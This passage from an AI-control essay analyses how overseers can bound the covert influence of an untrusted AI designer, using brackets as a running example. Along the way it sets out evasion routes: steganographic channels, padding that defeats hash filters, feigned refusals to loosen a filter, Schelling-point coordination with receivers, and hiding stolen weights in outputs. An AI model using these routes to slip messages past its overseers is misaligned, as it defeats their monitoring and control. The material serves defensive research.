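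Once the overseers have removed choices about representation, the remaining choices are between brackets that really differ. The last step in this part of Dalrymple's sequence is to put an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of behaviours. If the bound is too high, the overseers can lower it by treating similar brackets as equivalent and building only one of each kind.

Rounding does this for the bracket's fifty dimensions, each of which can vary by 0.2 mm. On a grid with steps of 0.1 mm, each dimension has three possible values, provided that the ends of its range lie on the grid. The fifty dimensions can then carry at most

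$$50\log_2 3 \approx 79 \text{ bits},$$

compared with about 216 bits for a gauge that reads to 0.01 mm. The new limit also applies to a program that reads the design file, because the extra decimal places have gone. Moving the grid by half a step would leave two values per dimension, or 50 bits. Setting every dimension to the middle of its range would leave none.

Rounding may weaken the bracket if passing the load test depends on several dimensions together. The designer might have made one rib slightly thicker to compensate for a slightly thinner one, and rounding could remove the extra thickness. If the rounded bracket fails, the overseers should not build the original instead, because a designer that expected this could deliberately submit brackets that fail after rounding and regain most of the freedom that rounding was meant to remove. The overseers can reject the bracket, but they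 have to count rejection as one more possible outcome.

Even 79 bits is enough for about ten characters of text. Dalrymple has suggested keeping the total very low, perhaps at two bits a day, so one such bracket would use up about 40 days' allowance. If too much freedom remains, he proposes random sampling. The overseers could also make the remaining choice themselves with a fixed rule.

### Taking the first valid design

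The overseers publish a fixed ranking of all possible designs and accept only the highest-ranked one that passes the tests, so there is one right answer even when many designs would pass.

Cryptographers use such rules to choose elliptic curves, equations that many encryption systems depend on. Someone who could choose a curve freely might pick one with a secret weakness. Black's proposed internet standard therefore uses the parameter with the smallest absolute value that meets a list of criteria. *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, Hamburg and Turner, 2016) specifies two curves for general use that are also determined by a list of required properties.

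The rule has to cover every valid design, including those the designer does not submit. If the designer submits a hundred brackets and the overseers take the highest-ranked one that passes, the designer can decide the result by leaving out any that rank above its favourite.

The overseers can use a solver to find the first passing bracket in the ranking without testing the candidates one at a time. Suppose the ranking works like a dictionary, with smaller values first. Once the overseers know that some rounded bracket passes, they use the solver to check whether any bracket with the smallest value for the first dimension passes. If so, they fix that value. If not, they check the middle value, and if no bracket with that value passes either, they fix the largest. They then do the same for the next dimension. Fifty dimensions take at most 100 checks, although there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$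 rounded brackets.

However, each question may be very hard to answer. Anyone can check a "yes" by testing the bracket that comes with it, but a "no" means that an enormous number of brackets all fail, and the proof may be extremely long. Fortnow and Grochow describe an example by Blass and Gurevich in which a normal form is easy to compute, but finding the first member of each group is about as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable number of such questions. Overseers who already have an easy normal form should therefore use it, even if its representative is not the first in any obvious order.

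The designer probably has more computing power than the overseers, so the overseers might ask it to find the first valid design and prove that it has done so. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies this arrangement. A checker with limited computing time questions an untrusted prover, then either accepts an answer or rejects. Each problem has one agreed answer. A dishonest prover can make the checker reject, but has only a small chance of making it accept a different answer, even one that would solve the problem. Such a designer could still send up to one bit by choosing whether to succeed or fail.

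Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works for matching two networks that are identical except for their labels. There may be many ways to match them. The prover proves that certain related networks do not match, which shows that its own match comes first among the possible ones. A fixed number of rounds of questions is enough, however large the networks are.

The prospects are worse for *NP-complete* problems, which include many scheduling and logic puzzles. Their solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no fixed number of rounds is enough for any NP-complete problem, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. This holds however the agreed answer is chosen, including by taking the first. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, a proof is possible, but the known method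 needs an extremely powerful prover.

Problems with only one solution are not necessarily easier. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Valiant and Vazirani that logic puzzles remain hard in general even when each has at most one solution. This result concerns the worst cases, and a particular bracket might be manageable. For problems that computers can already solve in reasonable time, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods for a checker to confirm the agreed answer much faster than it could find it.

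### When a better design comes later

The first valid design may be a poor one. If the order is unrelated to quality, on average half of the accepted designs will be better than the first.

One compromise is to let the designer choose from the first $K$ valid designs. This gives it up to $\log_2 K$ bits of choice, and on average only $1/(K+1)$ of all accepted designs are better than the best of the $K$. With $K = 8$, the designer gets up to 3 bits and the share of better designs is about 11%. With $K = 1{,}024$, it gets up to 10 bits and the share falls to about 0.1%. An untrusted designer might not pick the best of the $K$.

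The overseers could instead rank designs by quality, for example by putting lighter brackets first and using the dictionary order only to break ties. They would then get the lightest bracket that passes, but proving that no lighter one passes could be difficult. The lightest bracket is also likely to barely pass the load test, so a small error in the simulation could mean that it is unsafe. A dictionary order that starts with the smallest dimensions has a similar problem, because it makes the first few ribs as thin as the tests allow.

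### Who writes the order and the specification

A fixed order moves the choice from the designer to whoever wrote the order. If an engineer knows that the designer favours alloy A and she lists that alloy first, every bracket that can use it will. With four equally likely alloys, this again involves two selection bits, and the designer gets the alloy it favours without choosing anything. If the engineer also knows the designer's secrets and is cooperating with it, she can send a message through her choice of order.

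In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) measured how much freedom such an author can have. They wrote the paper as mock advice to an agency that wants to plant a weak curve in a public standard. They had no real weakness to exploit, so they looked for curves with the characters BADA55 in a coefficient, which happens by chance in about one in 136,000 curves.

Bernstein and colleagues began with rules that generate candidate curves from a familiar constant such as $\pi$ and take the first one that passes the public security tests. Whoever writes such a rule can choose among 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten versions of a scrambling function, and several ways to arrange the input, even though each finished rule looks as if it leaves no room for manipulation. Bernstein and colleagues combined these options into about a million plausible rules, or 20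 bits of choice. They tried the rules in a few hours on a computer cluster, and quite a few produced a curve with the chosen characters.

Simpler rules, which take the smallest number that works, still allowed hundreds of thousands of different curves, enough for an author to plant a weakness that affects only one curve in 100,000. Bernstein and colleagues also found that people who see a single rule have great difficulty imagining how many others would have looked equally reasonable.

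Overseers can reduce this risk by fixing an order before they know the job and using it for many jobs, which would make it harder for the author to aim for a particular bracket. Overseers should still count the plausible alternatives, because an order selected from a million carries up to 20 bits of the selector's choice.

The specification needs the same treatment if the designer helped to write it. Suppose the designer recommends one of six safety factors and one of ten minimum rib thicknesses, and the engineers would accept any of the 60 combinations. Even if each combination leads to exactly one bracket, the designer can choose among up to 60 brackets, which allows up to 5.9 bits of influence. A proof that the final specification allows only one bracket would not cover this earlier choice. The data-processing inequality doesn't help either, because the designer has influenced the conversion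 as well as the design. The engineers can write the specification themselves or add the designer's recommendations to the count.

An answer can look unique when the tests don't cover all of a design's behaviour. In the ten-input logic block with 24 untested combinations, only one pattern of tested outputs passes, but the designer can still choose the other 24 outputs. Query-only access would not prevent this if the overseers treated all passing circuits as equivalent, because users could query the untested inputs and get different answers from different circuits. The uniqueness proof has to cover the whole block. For example, the specification could require an output of 0 for every untested combination, which would remove the remaining 24 bits.

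The overseers can remove a choice this way without understanding its consequences. If two alloys pass every test but one would crack after two years, a rule that always specifies alloy A stops the designer from choosing between them, even though nobody knows about the crack. But if alloy A is the one that cracks, every bracket made under the rule will have the same fault.

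## Taking the choice away from the designer with randomness

If alloy A cracks, a rule that always specifies it puts the same fault in every bracket. With a fair random draw among the four alloys for each bracket, only about a quarter of the brackets would crack, and neither the designer nor the author of the rule could choose which ones. Overseers can make this draw themselves if they can easily generate designs that pass. For harder problems, they may need the designer's help to find even one such design, so they need a way to add randomness while the designer still does the searching.

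### Fischer's random filter

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Simon Fischer, 2024) proposes a method for limiting the designer's choice with randomness. Before asking for a design, the overseers randomly rule out nearly all possible designs, and the designer must choose from the rest. If dangerous designs are rare enough, the overseers can rule out enough designs that probably no dangerous ones remain but plenty of acceptable ones do.

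Nobody can go through all the designs one by one, so the overseers use a *hash function*, a short calculation that turns any design file into a number from 0 to $m-1$. They pick the function at random from a large family and allow only designs whose number is 0, about one in $m$.

One suitable family uses odd-or-even conditions like those ApproxMC adds when it counts solutions. For each condition, the overseers pick a random subset of the bit positions in the file and toss a coin to decide whether the number of ones in those positions must be odd or even. With 70 such conditions, about one file in $2^{70}$ satisfies all of them.

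The method needs a *strongly universal* family of functions, which means that a randomly picked function gives a design any particular number with probability $1/m$, and that the numbers for any two different designs are independent. A completely random filter would need a separate random decision for every possible design, or $2^l$ decisions for files of $l$ bits. Picking a strongly universal function can take a number of random bits only roughly proportional to $l$.

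The designer has to know the hash function to search, so Fischer includes it in the designer's task. The task is to minimise a score that reaches zero only if the design passes every test and has a hash of 0. The overseers then check the answer by running the tests and calculating the hash. The idea comes from blockchains, where computers prove they have done some work by finding data with an unusual hash.

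### The two ways it can fail

Write $A$ for the accepted set and $D$ for the dangerous designs in it, with vertical bars for the number of designs in a set. The filter fails if it lets a dangerous design through. Each dangerous design gets through with probability $1/m$, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{a dangerous design remains}] \le \frac{|D|}{m}.$$

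The filter also fails if it leaves no acceptable design. Let $N$ be the number of accepted designs that remain, which is $|A|/m$ on average. Each accepted design adds 1 to $N$ with probability $1/m$ and otherwise adds nothing, so its contribution has a variance of $\frac1m\left(1-\frac1m\right)$. Because the hashes of any two designs are independent, the variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = \frac{|A|}{m}\left(1-\frac1m\right) < \frac{|A|}{m}.$$

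If no accepted design remains, $N$ has missed its average by the whole of $|A|/m$. Chebyshev's inequality states that the chance of missing the average by at least $t$ is at most the variance divided by $t^2$. Setting $t = |A|/m$ gives

$$\Pr[N=0] \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{(|A|/m)^2} < \frac{m}{|A|}.$$

The overseers therefore want $m$ to be much larger than $|D|$ and much smaller than $|A|$. Suppose $2^{100}$ brackets would pass the tests, $2^{40}$ of these are dangerous, and $m = 2^{70}$. The chance that a dangerous bracket remains is at most $2^{40}/2^{70} = 2^{-30}$, a little under one in a billion. The chance that no acceptable bracket remains is at most $2^{70}/2^{100}$, which is also $2^{-30}$. About $2^{30}$ acceptable brackets, or just over a billion, should remain, with a standard deviation of only about 33,000, so the overseers can predict the number well.

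The designer can choose freely among that billion, so it can still send up to about 30 message bits. Other values of $m$ give different compromises:

| $m$ | Chance that a dangerous design remains | Accepted designs remaining | Designer's choice | Chance that no accepted design remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{50}$ | at most $2^{-10}$ | about $2^{50}$ | 50 bits | at most $2^{-50}$ |
| $2^{70}$ | at most $2^{-30}$ | about $2^{30}$ | 30 bits | at most $2^{-30}$ |
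| $2^{90}$ | at most $2^{-50}$ | about $2^{10}$ | 10 bits | at most $2^{-10}$ |
| $2^{97}$ | at most $2^{-57}$ | about 8 | 3 bits | at most 1/8 |

The filter in effect limits how much the designer can raise the probability of any single design. In a fair draw from the accepted set, each bracket has probability $2^{-100}$. The filter allows any particular bracket with probability $2^{-70}$, and the designer can submit only what it allows, so no bracket can become more than $2^{30}$ times as likely as in a fair draw. This protects against rare dangers much more strongly than a 30-bit limit on KL divergence, which is only an average.

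The guarantee assumes that the set of dangerous designs does not depend on the filter. That is reasonable for a crack, since the metal behaves the same way whatever the hash function, but not for a message. A designer and a receiver who both know the filter can number the remaining designs and use the numbering as a new code. Only the count of remaining designs limits the length of such messages, in this case to about 30 bits.

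The overseers should also finalize the tests before they draw the random function, and the designer should have no influence over the draw. A designer that could pick from $2^{30}$ random functions would have a good chance of finding one that lets a dangerous bracket through.

### How strict to make the filter

Fischer leaves open how to choose $m$ in practice. He suggests estimating the number of acceptable answers from similar, easier problems with known solutions, and a model counter could sometimes give a better estimate. The number of dangerous designs is harder to estimate. Fischer argues that there must be comparatively few, because a design that serves some elaborate hidden aim is very difficult to devise. One example from the discussion of his post is a backdoor that very few valid programs would contain, because it needs a particular piece of code, a compiler bug and a hardware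 timing fault.

Simpler dangers may be common. If every bracket in one of the four alloys cracks, perhaps a quarter of the accepted set is dangerous, and no value of $m$ removes those brackets and keeps the others. The method also cannot help much where most valid programs are insecure. Fischer therefore recommends it only for goals that most acceptable outputs would achieve safely.

But the overseers can set $m$ without knowing $|D|$. A larger $m$ always lowers the bound on danger but raises the chance that no acceptable design remains, so they can raise $m$ toward $|A|$ until that chance reaches the highest they will accept. If they can accept a failure rate of one in 1,000, they can set $m$ to about $|A|/1{,}000$ and leave the designer about 10 bits of choice.

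The other drawback is the extra searching. With $m = 2^{70}$, a designer that produced a billion acceptable brackets a second and checked each hash would need about 37,000 years on average to find one that passed. It would have to use the structure of the conditions instead, for instance by giving them to a solver together with the tests, and the solver might never finish. A commenter on the post pointed out that extra conditions might force people to train a more powerful system than the job otherwise needs, which could itself be dangerous.

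A smaller $m$ might be enough if the designer's abilities are limited, because the designer might not be able to find the few dangerous designs that would probably remain. Fischer notes that this works only if, as the filter gets stricter, the difficulty of finding acceptable designs does not grow faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones. He has not explored this assumption in detail. The version with a large $m$ does not need it, since a designer cannot submit a dangerous design if none remains.

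### How padding defeats the filter

Suppose the file format has a comment field of 1,000 bits that no test reads. Each bracket now has $2^{1000}$ versions, which differ only in their comments. The number of acceptable files rises to $2^{1100}$, and the number of dangerous ones to $2^{1040}$. If the overseers keep $m = 2^{70}$, the bound on the chance that a dangerous file remains becomes

$$\frac{2^{1040}}{2^{70}} = 2^{970}.$$

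A bound greater than 1 gives no protection, and about $2^{970}$ dangerous files should remain. The designer can take any dangerous bracket and look for a comment that gives a hash of 0. The chance that no such comment exists is less than $2^{70}/2^{1000}$, or $2^{-930}$, by the same use of Chebyshev's inequality as before. A computer can find the comment almost at once, because the odd-or-even conditions are linear equations.

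Much less padding would defeat the filter. The order of a bracket's 20 surfaces provides 61 bits, which would raise the number of dangerous files from $2^{40}$ to $2^{101}$. With $m = 2^{70}$, about two billion of them would remain.

If the overseers know that every bracket has exactly 1,000 bits of padding, they can restore the original protection by raising $m$ to $2^{1070}$. But some designs may have more equivalent versions than others. If the dangerous brackets had 61 bits of padding and the safe ones had none, there would be about twice as many dangerous files as safe ones, and no value of $m$ would help.

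The overseers therefore have to convert designs to a normal form first, and apply both the tests and the hash to the converted design. If they calculated the hash before converting, the designer could use the comment to get a hash of 0, and the conversion would then delete the comment and leave the dangerous bracket. If the overseers round dimensions, they should also do that before hashing, so that the designer can't use the last decimal places in the same way.

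When a normal form is too hard to compute, the overseers might use an invariant instead. For a small logic block, they could hash the complete table of outputs. All circuits with the same behaviour would then get the same hash, so redrawing the circuit would not help the designer.

### When the designer withholds an answer

Overseers who don't know how many acceptable designs exist might start with a very large $m$ and lower it until the designer answers. A commenter on the post suggested doing this for mathematical proofs, so that the designer would have only a few proofs to choose from when it first found one. Fischer considers this quite dangerous, because a designer might pretend to have no answer until $m$ is low enough for it to give a dangerous one.

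With the bracket's numbers, an honest and capable designer would usually answer when $m$ was around $2^{100}$. A deceptive designer could keep refusing until $m$ fell to about $2^{40}$, when a dangerous bracket would probably remain. Overseers who did not know the size of the accepted set would see these refusals as evidence that the problem was difficult.

The overseers can limit the risk by deciding in advance how far they will lower $m$. Suppose they begin with 100 odd-or-even conditions, drop one after each refusal, and stop at 70. Each filter allows everything that the stricter ones allowed, so any dangerous bracket available at an earlier stage is also available at the last. The total risk is therefore the risk at the last stage, which is at most $2^{-30}$. If they draw new conditions at each stage, the risks add up, but to less than $2^{-29}$. If the designer has not answered by the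 last stage, the overseers have to do without the bracket.

The designer can still exert some influence by refusing to answer. It could answer at any of 31 stages or not at all, and these 32 outcomes can carry 5 bits to a receiver who sees them. In the post's discussion, a commenter estimated the channel at one bit per question. Fischer agreed and thought the total could be much worse if the designer tricked people into asking more questions or relaxing the filter too far.

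Fischer suggests catching a designer that withholds answers by giving the same problem to different designers, or to modified versions of the same one, and comparing the results. Overseers could then scrap or retrain a designer that claimed to have no answer when another found one. To avoid this, a deceptive designer would have to predict which problems people or other AI systems could solve.

The overseers could also include jobs they already know an answer to. They would pick the random subsets as usual, then set each condition to "odd" or "even" so that a bracket they already have meets them all, instead of tossing coins. A designer that claimed no bracket met the conditions would be wrong, and it could not tell from the conditions that the job was a test. This would expose a designer that refused regularly, although an innocent designer might also fail to find the bracket.

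### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use randomness differently. They choose at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a reference distribution. For example, overseers could use a public sampling program to generate 1,000 brackets that pass, rank them by weight, and choose one at random from the lightest ten, which makes $q$ about 1/100.

The average hidden harm is then at most $1/q$ times that of the reference distribution, provided that hidden effects can only be harmful. If the sampling program's brackets cause two dollars of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's brackets cause at most 200 dollars on average. The bound holds for every kind of harm, so the overseers do not have to know what could go wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes the attraction of quantilizers as letting people trust a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

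MIRI reports that quantilizers are also optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way. If a strategy raised some design's probability by a factor of more than $1/q$, it would exceed the limit whenever all the hidden harm came from that design. A strategy that stays within the limit for every possible kind of harm therefore has to cap every design's probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap by giving the best designs as much probability as it allows.

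The guarantee can fail if hidden effects are sometimes very good as well as very bad. The reference distribution may do little harm overall only because great benefits offset great harms, and a quantilizer might discard the beneficial designs and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the reference distribution keeps a guarantee. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers can behave badly when they make the same kind of choice repeatedly.

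Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the system was a poor measure of what the experimenter wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. By the true measure, quantilizers did better on all three tasks than systems trained simply to maximise the given score. But they clearly beat imitation of human players only on a task with a simulated hopping robot, and only with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is too strong.

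A quantilizer protects people from a flawed score only if its draw is actually random. An untrusted designer could pick its favourite bracket and claim to have drawn it at random. The overseers can make the draw themselves when $q$ is 1/100, but not when only one random candidate in $2^{100}$ passes the tests. Fischer's filter is useful in the second case because the designer does the search while the overseers control the randomness.

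The two methods are closely related, because if $m$ equals the number of acceptable designs, about one of them remains, and the result is close to a fair draw from the accepted set. Fischer notes that this approximates a quantilizer whose reference distribution is uniform over all possible outputs. However, the general cost bound is useless here. If $2^{300}$ files are possible and $2^{100}$ pass, then $q = 2^{-200}$, and the bound allows $2^{200}$ times as much harm as a random file would do. The protection instead comes from dangerous designs being a small share of those that pass.

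Both methods may give up some quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as a practical safeguard on the expectation that they would reduce performance too much, since they restrict all of a system's planning and not just the dangerous parts. This objection is serious for a system that has to plan and act in general, but weaker for a bracket, because engineers can write the quality they need into the tests. If the tests require a bracket under 400 grams, any random bracket that passes will meet that limit. The engineers lose only the further improvement an unrestricted search might have found, though a more demanding test leaves fewer acceptable designs for the filter to work with.

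### Certified randomness and the average correct design

Dalrymple has suggested a related method for problems that have too many valid behaviours to reduce the designer's choice to a few bits. The AI system would produce a sampler, a program that turns random numbers into designs, and the overseers would supply *certified randomness*, random numbers with evidence that nobody chose them. Without that evidence, a designer might be able to try a million random inputs and keep the one it liked best, which would give it about 20 bits of choice even with a perfectly fair sampler.

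Training would encourage the sampler to spread its choices widely among the valid designs, which Dalrymple calls *entropy regularization*. He suggests using generative flow networks for this, which are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. If every valid design gets the same score, a perfectly trained network produces each one equally often.

The overseers would then cap the KL divergence between the sampler's behaviour and the average of all correct behaviours. When each correct behaviour is a single fixed design, this average gives every valid design the same probability. Capping the divergence for each hidden state would limit both message bits and selection bits. Dalrymple has not worked out all the details and describes the bound as a hope.

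In reply, another participant doubted that the leak could reach zero. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ bits usually multiplies the computing time by something like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. He thought the leak might in practice be about a bit per sentence, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 sentences. Keeping the leak that small could rule out passing a gigabyte but not a short message.

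The formula in this reply is less discouraging than its conclusion. With a factor of $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, reducing the leak from half a bit to a millionth of a bit would take only about 20 times as much computing, and 1,000 sentences would then leak a thousandth of a bit in total. The leak still couldn't be reduced to zero, but making it very small might be practical.

Confirming that the leak is so small may be much harder. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ valid brackets, and a designer uses a secret key to split them into two halves and always draws from the half that encodes its message. Each bracket then carries one bit. Overseers without the key would see brackets that look random. They could distinguish the secret half from the full set only by its repeats, and they would not expect a repeat until they had drawn about $2^{50}$ brackets. Watching the output would take far too long, so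 they would have to derive the bound from the sampler's code or the way it was built.

Even a proven KL limit would leave some room for rare dangers. A per-design limit would be safer, but it would be harder to prove for a trained network.

### Rerunning a model to check its output

Researchers have tested one part of this approach, recording the random numbers a program used and running it again. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a company whose language model runs on a server that an intruder controls. The intruder could hide stolen data, including the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), in the model's answers. Rerunning the model to check its answers limits how much stolen data they can carry without raising an alarm.

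A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a probability and uses a random number to choose one. All these random numbers come from a starting number called the *seed*. A second run with the same model, question and seed should therefore produce the same tokens.

In the proposed system, a secure log records each question, answer and seed. A separate trusted server picks some answers to check at random, and the intruder cannot predict which. For each position in a picked answer, the server works out which token the model should have chosen and compares it with the token that appears there. This takes less computing than producing the original answer because the server processes the whole answer at once instead of generating it again token by token.

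The two runs don't always match, even without interference, because computers round numbers as they calculate and a different order of operations can change the result slightly. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, such differences left more than one plausible choice for only about 2% of tokens. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest run with the same seed, and it accepts tokens that rounding errors could easily explain.

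The number of accepted choices again limits the hidden information, and here those choices are the tokens that the server would accept at each position. The likelihood estimates are imperfect, and for the largest model about 0.1% of honest tokens received the most suspicious score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a middle category for tokens that look suspicious but rank among the model's most probable choices. With a cut-off of eight choices, each such token counts for at most 3 bits.

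The researchers tested the check on four openly available models with about 3 billion to 30 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. Each model answered 500 questions from real conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, so an intruder would need more than 200 times as long to send the same data. For example, an intruder who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about a day, hidden in 1,000 gigabytes of daily answers, would need over 200 days. The researchers calculated this slowdown from the limit and did not time an actual leak.

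The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. Its abstract gives "less than $10^{-2}$" (less than 1%), while its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ *percent* (0.01%). The figure to use is 0.01%, which is consistent with both statements and which the researchers also give when they summarise the work elsewhere. The difference matters in practice because the check classifies individual tokens. If the rate applies to each token, 0.01% would mean at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, while 1% would mean at least one in more than 99% of them.

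A limit of 0.5% protects large secrets much better than small ones. With 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, it allows up to 5 gigabytes of hidden data, or 40 billion bits, compared with the two bits a day that Dalrymple suggested. If a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each freely chosen token could carry about 17 bits, so a 500-token answer under the limit could carry about 43 bits.

The limit may be lower if the receiver does not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues show that if 2% of positions allow two tokens each, and the intruder has little time to search for favourable answers, an answer can carry slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. (Another formula in the paper should give a tighter limit, but it gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it probably contains a mistake.) The researchers caution that an intruder might find questions for which more positions have several plausible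 tokens. Their results assume that the log and the trusted server are secure, and that the intruder has no other channel, such as timing.

Overseers could apply the same check to a program that designs brackets. They would supply the seed, log the specification and the design, and rerun some jobs on a separate computer. If they could make the program fully reproducible, any difference between the rerun and the logged design would be a reason to reject the bracket.

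This would confirm that the bracket came from the approved program and the overseers' random numbers, but not that the program is trustworthy. Rinberg and colleagues say their check does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Likewise, if the designer's weights lead it to specify alloy A for one customer and alloy B for another, a rerun will produce the same alloys and the brackets will pass.

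## Whether a small number of bits means a small amount of harm

A designer that specifies alloy A for one customer and alloy B for another may control only a single bit, and overseers might decide that one bit is too little to worry about. Their reasoning would go like this:

1. At most $k$ bits can pass from the designer through an approved design.
2. A message or a choice that does serious harm needs more than $k$ bits.
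3. Therefore the designer cannot do serious harm through approved designs.

Overseers can establish the limit of $k$ bits by counting the accepted designs, converting them to a normal form or filtering them at random, but none of these methods shows that serious harm needs many bits. Some kinds of harm clearly do need many, since a thief who wants a company's two-megabyte design file has to receive about 16 million bits. Other kinds may need only one bit, such as a burglary where the burglar only has to know whether anyone is at home.

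### Messages too short to do harm

The low-bandwidth oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke depends on the idea that harmful messages are long. The most extreme version answers a single question with only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either word would lead anyone to release the oracle. For more general answers, they suggest estimating $K$, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only shorter messages. If $K$ were 20 bits, the oracle could send any of the roughly one million messages of up to 19 bits, and nobody would have to read them all beforehand. In 2019, *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, still described the low-bandwidth oracle as one of the two designs that seemed safest.

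An oracle that cared about the long run could get around the length limit by sending a harmful message in instalments, each shorter than $K$. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an *episodic* reward, which means that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many questions later. In one of their examples, the oracle picks the company from a list $L$ whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week it receives

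$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r$ is the rank of the company it picked. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends, so the oracle gains nothing from the first instalment of a message that would pay off next month.

For a bracket, the overseers could settle the reward as soon as the tests finish. A designer that cared only about this reward would have no reason to prefer a bracket that cracks after two years. Unlike a count of accepted designs, this protection depends on what the designer wants. Armstrong and O'Rourke are deliberately pessimistic about the oracle's intelligence, but they assume it pursues the reward they give it. A designer that had acquired another aim could still send its message in instalments.

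A list of safe answers can also leave room for other kinds of influence. If investors trust the oracle, a company's share price could rise because the oracle named it, making the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for this kind of oracle are those where giving an unlikely outcome as the answer can make it likely. With 1,000 companies on the list, an answer carries at most 10 bits. Even if none of the answers would lead to the oracle's release, the choice among them could still move a great deal of money.

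The hardest part is estimating $K$. Detailed instructions for sabotaging a factory might take thousands of bits, but someone who already has them needs only a signal to begin. The length of the shortest harmful message therefore depends on what the receiver already knows.

### One bit about the most damaging fact

Two people can agree that a lamp in a window means the guards have left. The lamp carries only one bit, but the plan it triggers might fill a book. Their agreement is a shared codebook, and limiting how many bits the lamp can send does not limit what the codebook contains.

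Schroeder de Witt argues that capable AI systems could share much of a codebook without agreeing on one. His argument relies on *Schelling points*, which are options that stand out to people who cannot consult each other. Two strangers who had to meet in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station at noon. Likewise, a sender and a receiver with similar knowledge of the world might both recognise which fact in a confidential file would do the most damage. The sender could then use the whole channel to convey the fact itself, without explaining what the message is about.

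Suppose a customer's files show whether she is about to run out of money. If she is, and her main supplier finds out, it will stop deliveries and her business will fail. The files contain millions of bits, but whether she is solvent can be conveyed in one. A designer could give her bracket a 3 mm corner if she is solvent and a 4 mm corner if she is not, and an AI system working for the supplier could learn which by measuring the part.

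Schroeder de Witt partly agrees with the objection that this is ordinary data compression, and that Lampson's limit on the bits his bill could carry already allowed for any code the sender might use. The limit on bits remains correct, but people often read it as a limit on harm too, which assumes that the sender will not concentrate on the most damaging fact. A *strategic* sender considers what the receiver will do with the message, so it has a reason to choose a credit score over any other fragment of a record, whereas an ordinary program that leaks data does not.

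Related ideas are older. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that short private recommendations can coordinate people's choices, much as a traffic light settles which drivers go first. Security researchers also have ways to measure leakage by what an attacker gains from it. Schroeder de Witt credits both lines of work and claims only to have applied the idea to confinement.

His note contains no theorem or experiment of its own. As evidence that AI systems share Schelling points, he cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents' success at coordinating depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge.

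This makes a single bracket sent between strangers a fairly weak case. The supplier's system would have to guess that the message was about solvency, which of the bracket's fifty dimensions carried it, and whether a large value meant solvent or insolvent. Even if it knew the topic, it would have to choose among 100 combinations of dimension and meaning. A later copy of the designer with access to the company's archives would be much more likely to guess correctly.

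### When the inference still works

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if the overseers can also establish at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The channel's capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could single out.

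A program that sorts a bracket's surfaces meets the condition on strategy, because engineers can read its code and see that it only sorts. They can't check a designer trained on data this way, because nobody has a complete specification of how it behaves. Armstrong and O'Rourke's episodic reward could be seen as an attempt to train a designer that has no reason to plan ahead. But if overseers could confirm that the training had worked, they would have much less need to limit bits.

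Whether the condition on shared knowledge is met depends on the receiver. A machining program that keeps no memory between jobs and follows fixed rules probably meets it, but an AI system trained on much the same text as the designer probably does not. Overseers might test for a shared code by posing as a receiver, but Schroeder de Witt points out that this test fails if the designer and the receiver can authenticate their messages. A lack of shared knowledge also does not prevent physical harm, because a bracket that cracks can cause damage without a receiver.

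The condition on capacity is easy to meet when the harm requires a long message. At two bits a day, the two-megabyte design file would take about 22,000 years to leak. The condition is much harder to meet for a yes-or-no fact, which has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If only one customer in 1,000 is close to insolvency, the entropy is about 0.011 bits. A receiver who can read the design without errors gets up to one bit from a choice between two brackets, so the overseers would have to leave the designer no choice and hide refusals and delivery times from the receiver. Random noise could reduce the capacity to a fraction of a bit.

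Even a capacity below the entropy of the damaging fact may be too high to limit the harm. If a yes-or-no fact has two equally likely answers and a channel reverses the answer 11% of the time, the channel's capacity is 0.5 bits, half the entropy of the fact, yet the receiver gets the right answer 89% of the time. With a capacity of 0.1 bits the receiver can still be right 68% of the time, and with 0.01 bits about 56%. Schroeder de Witt seems to recognise this elsewhere in the note, where he writes that limiting the harm would require the channel to carry "almost no information" about the damaging fact, and his condition needs this stricter wording.

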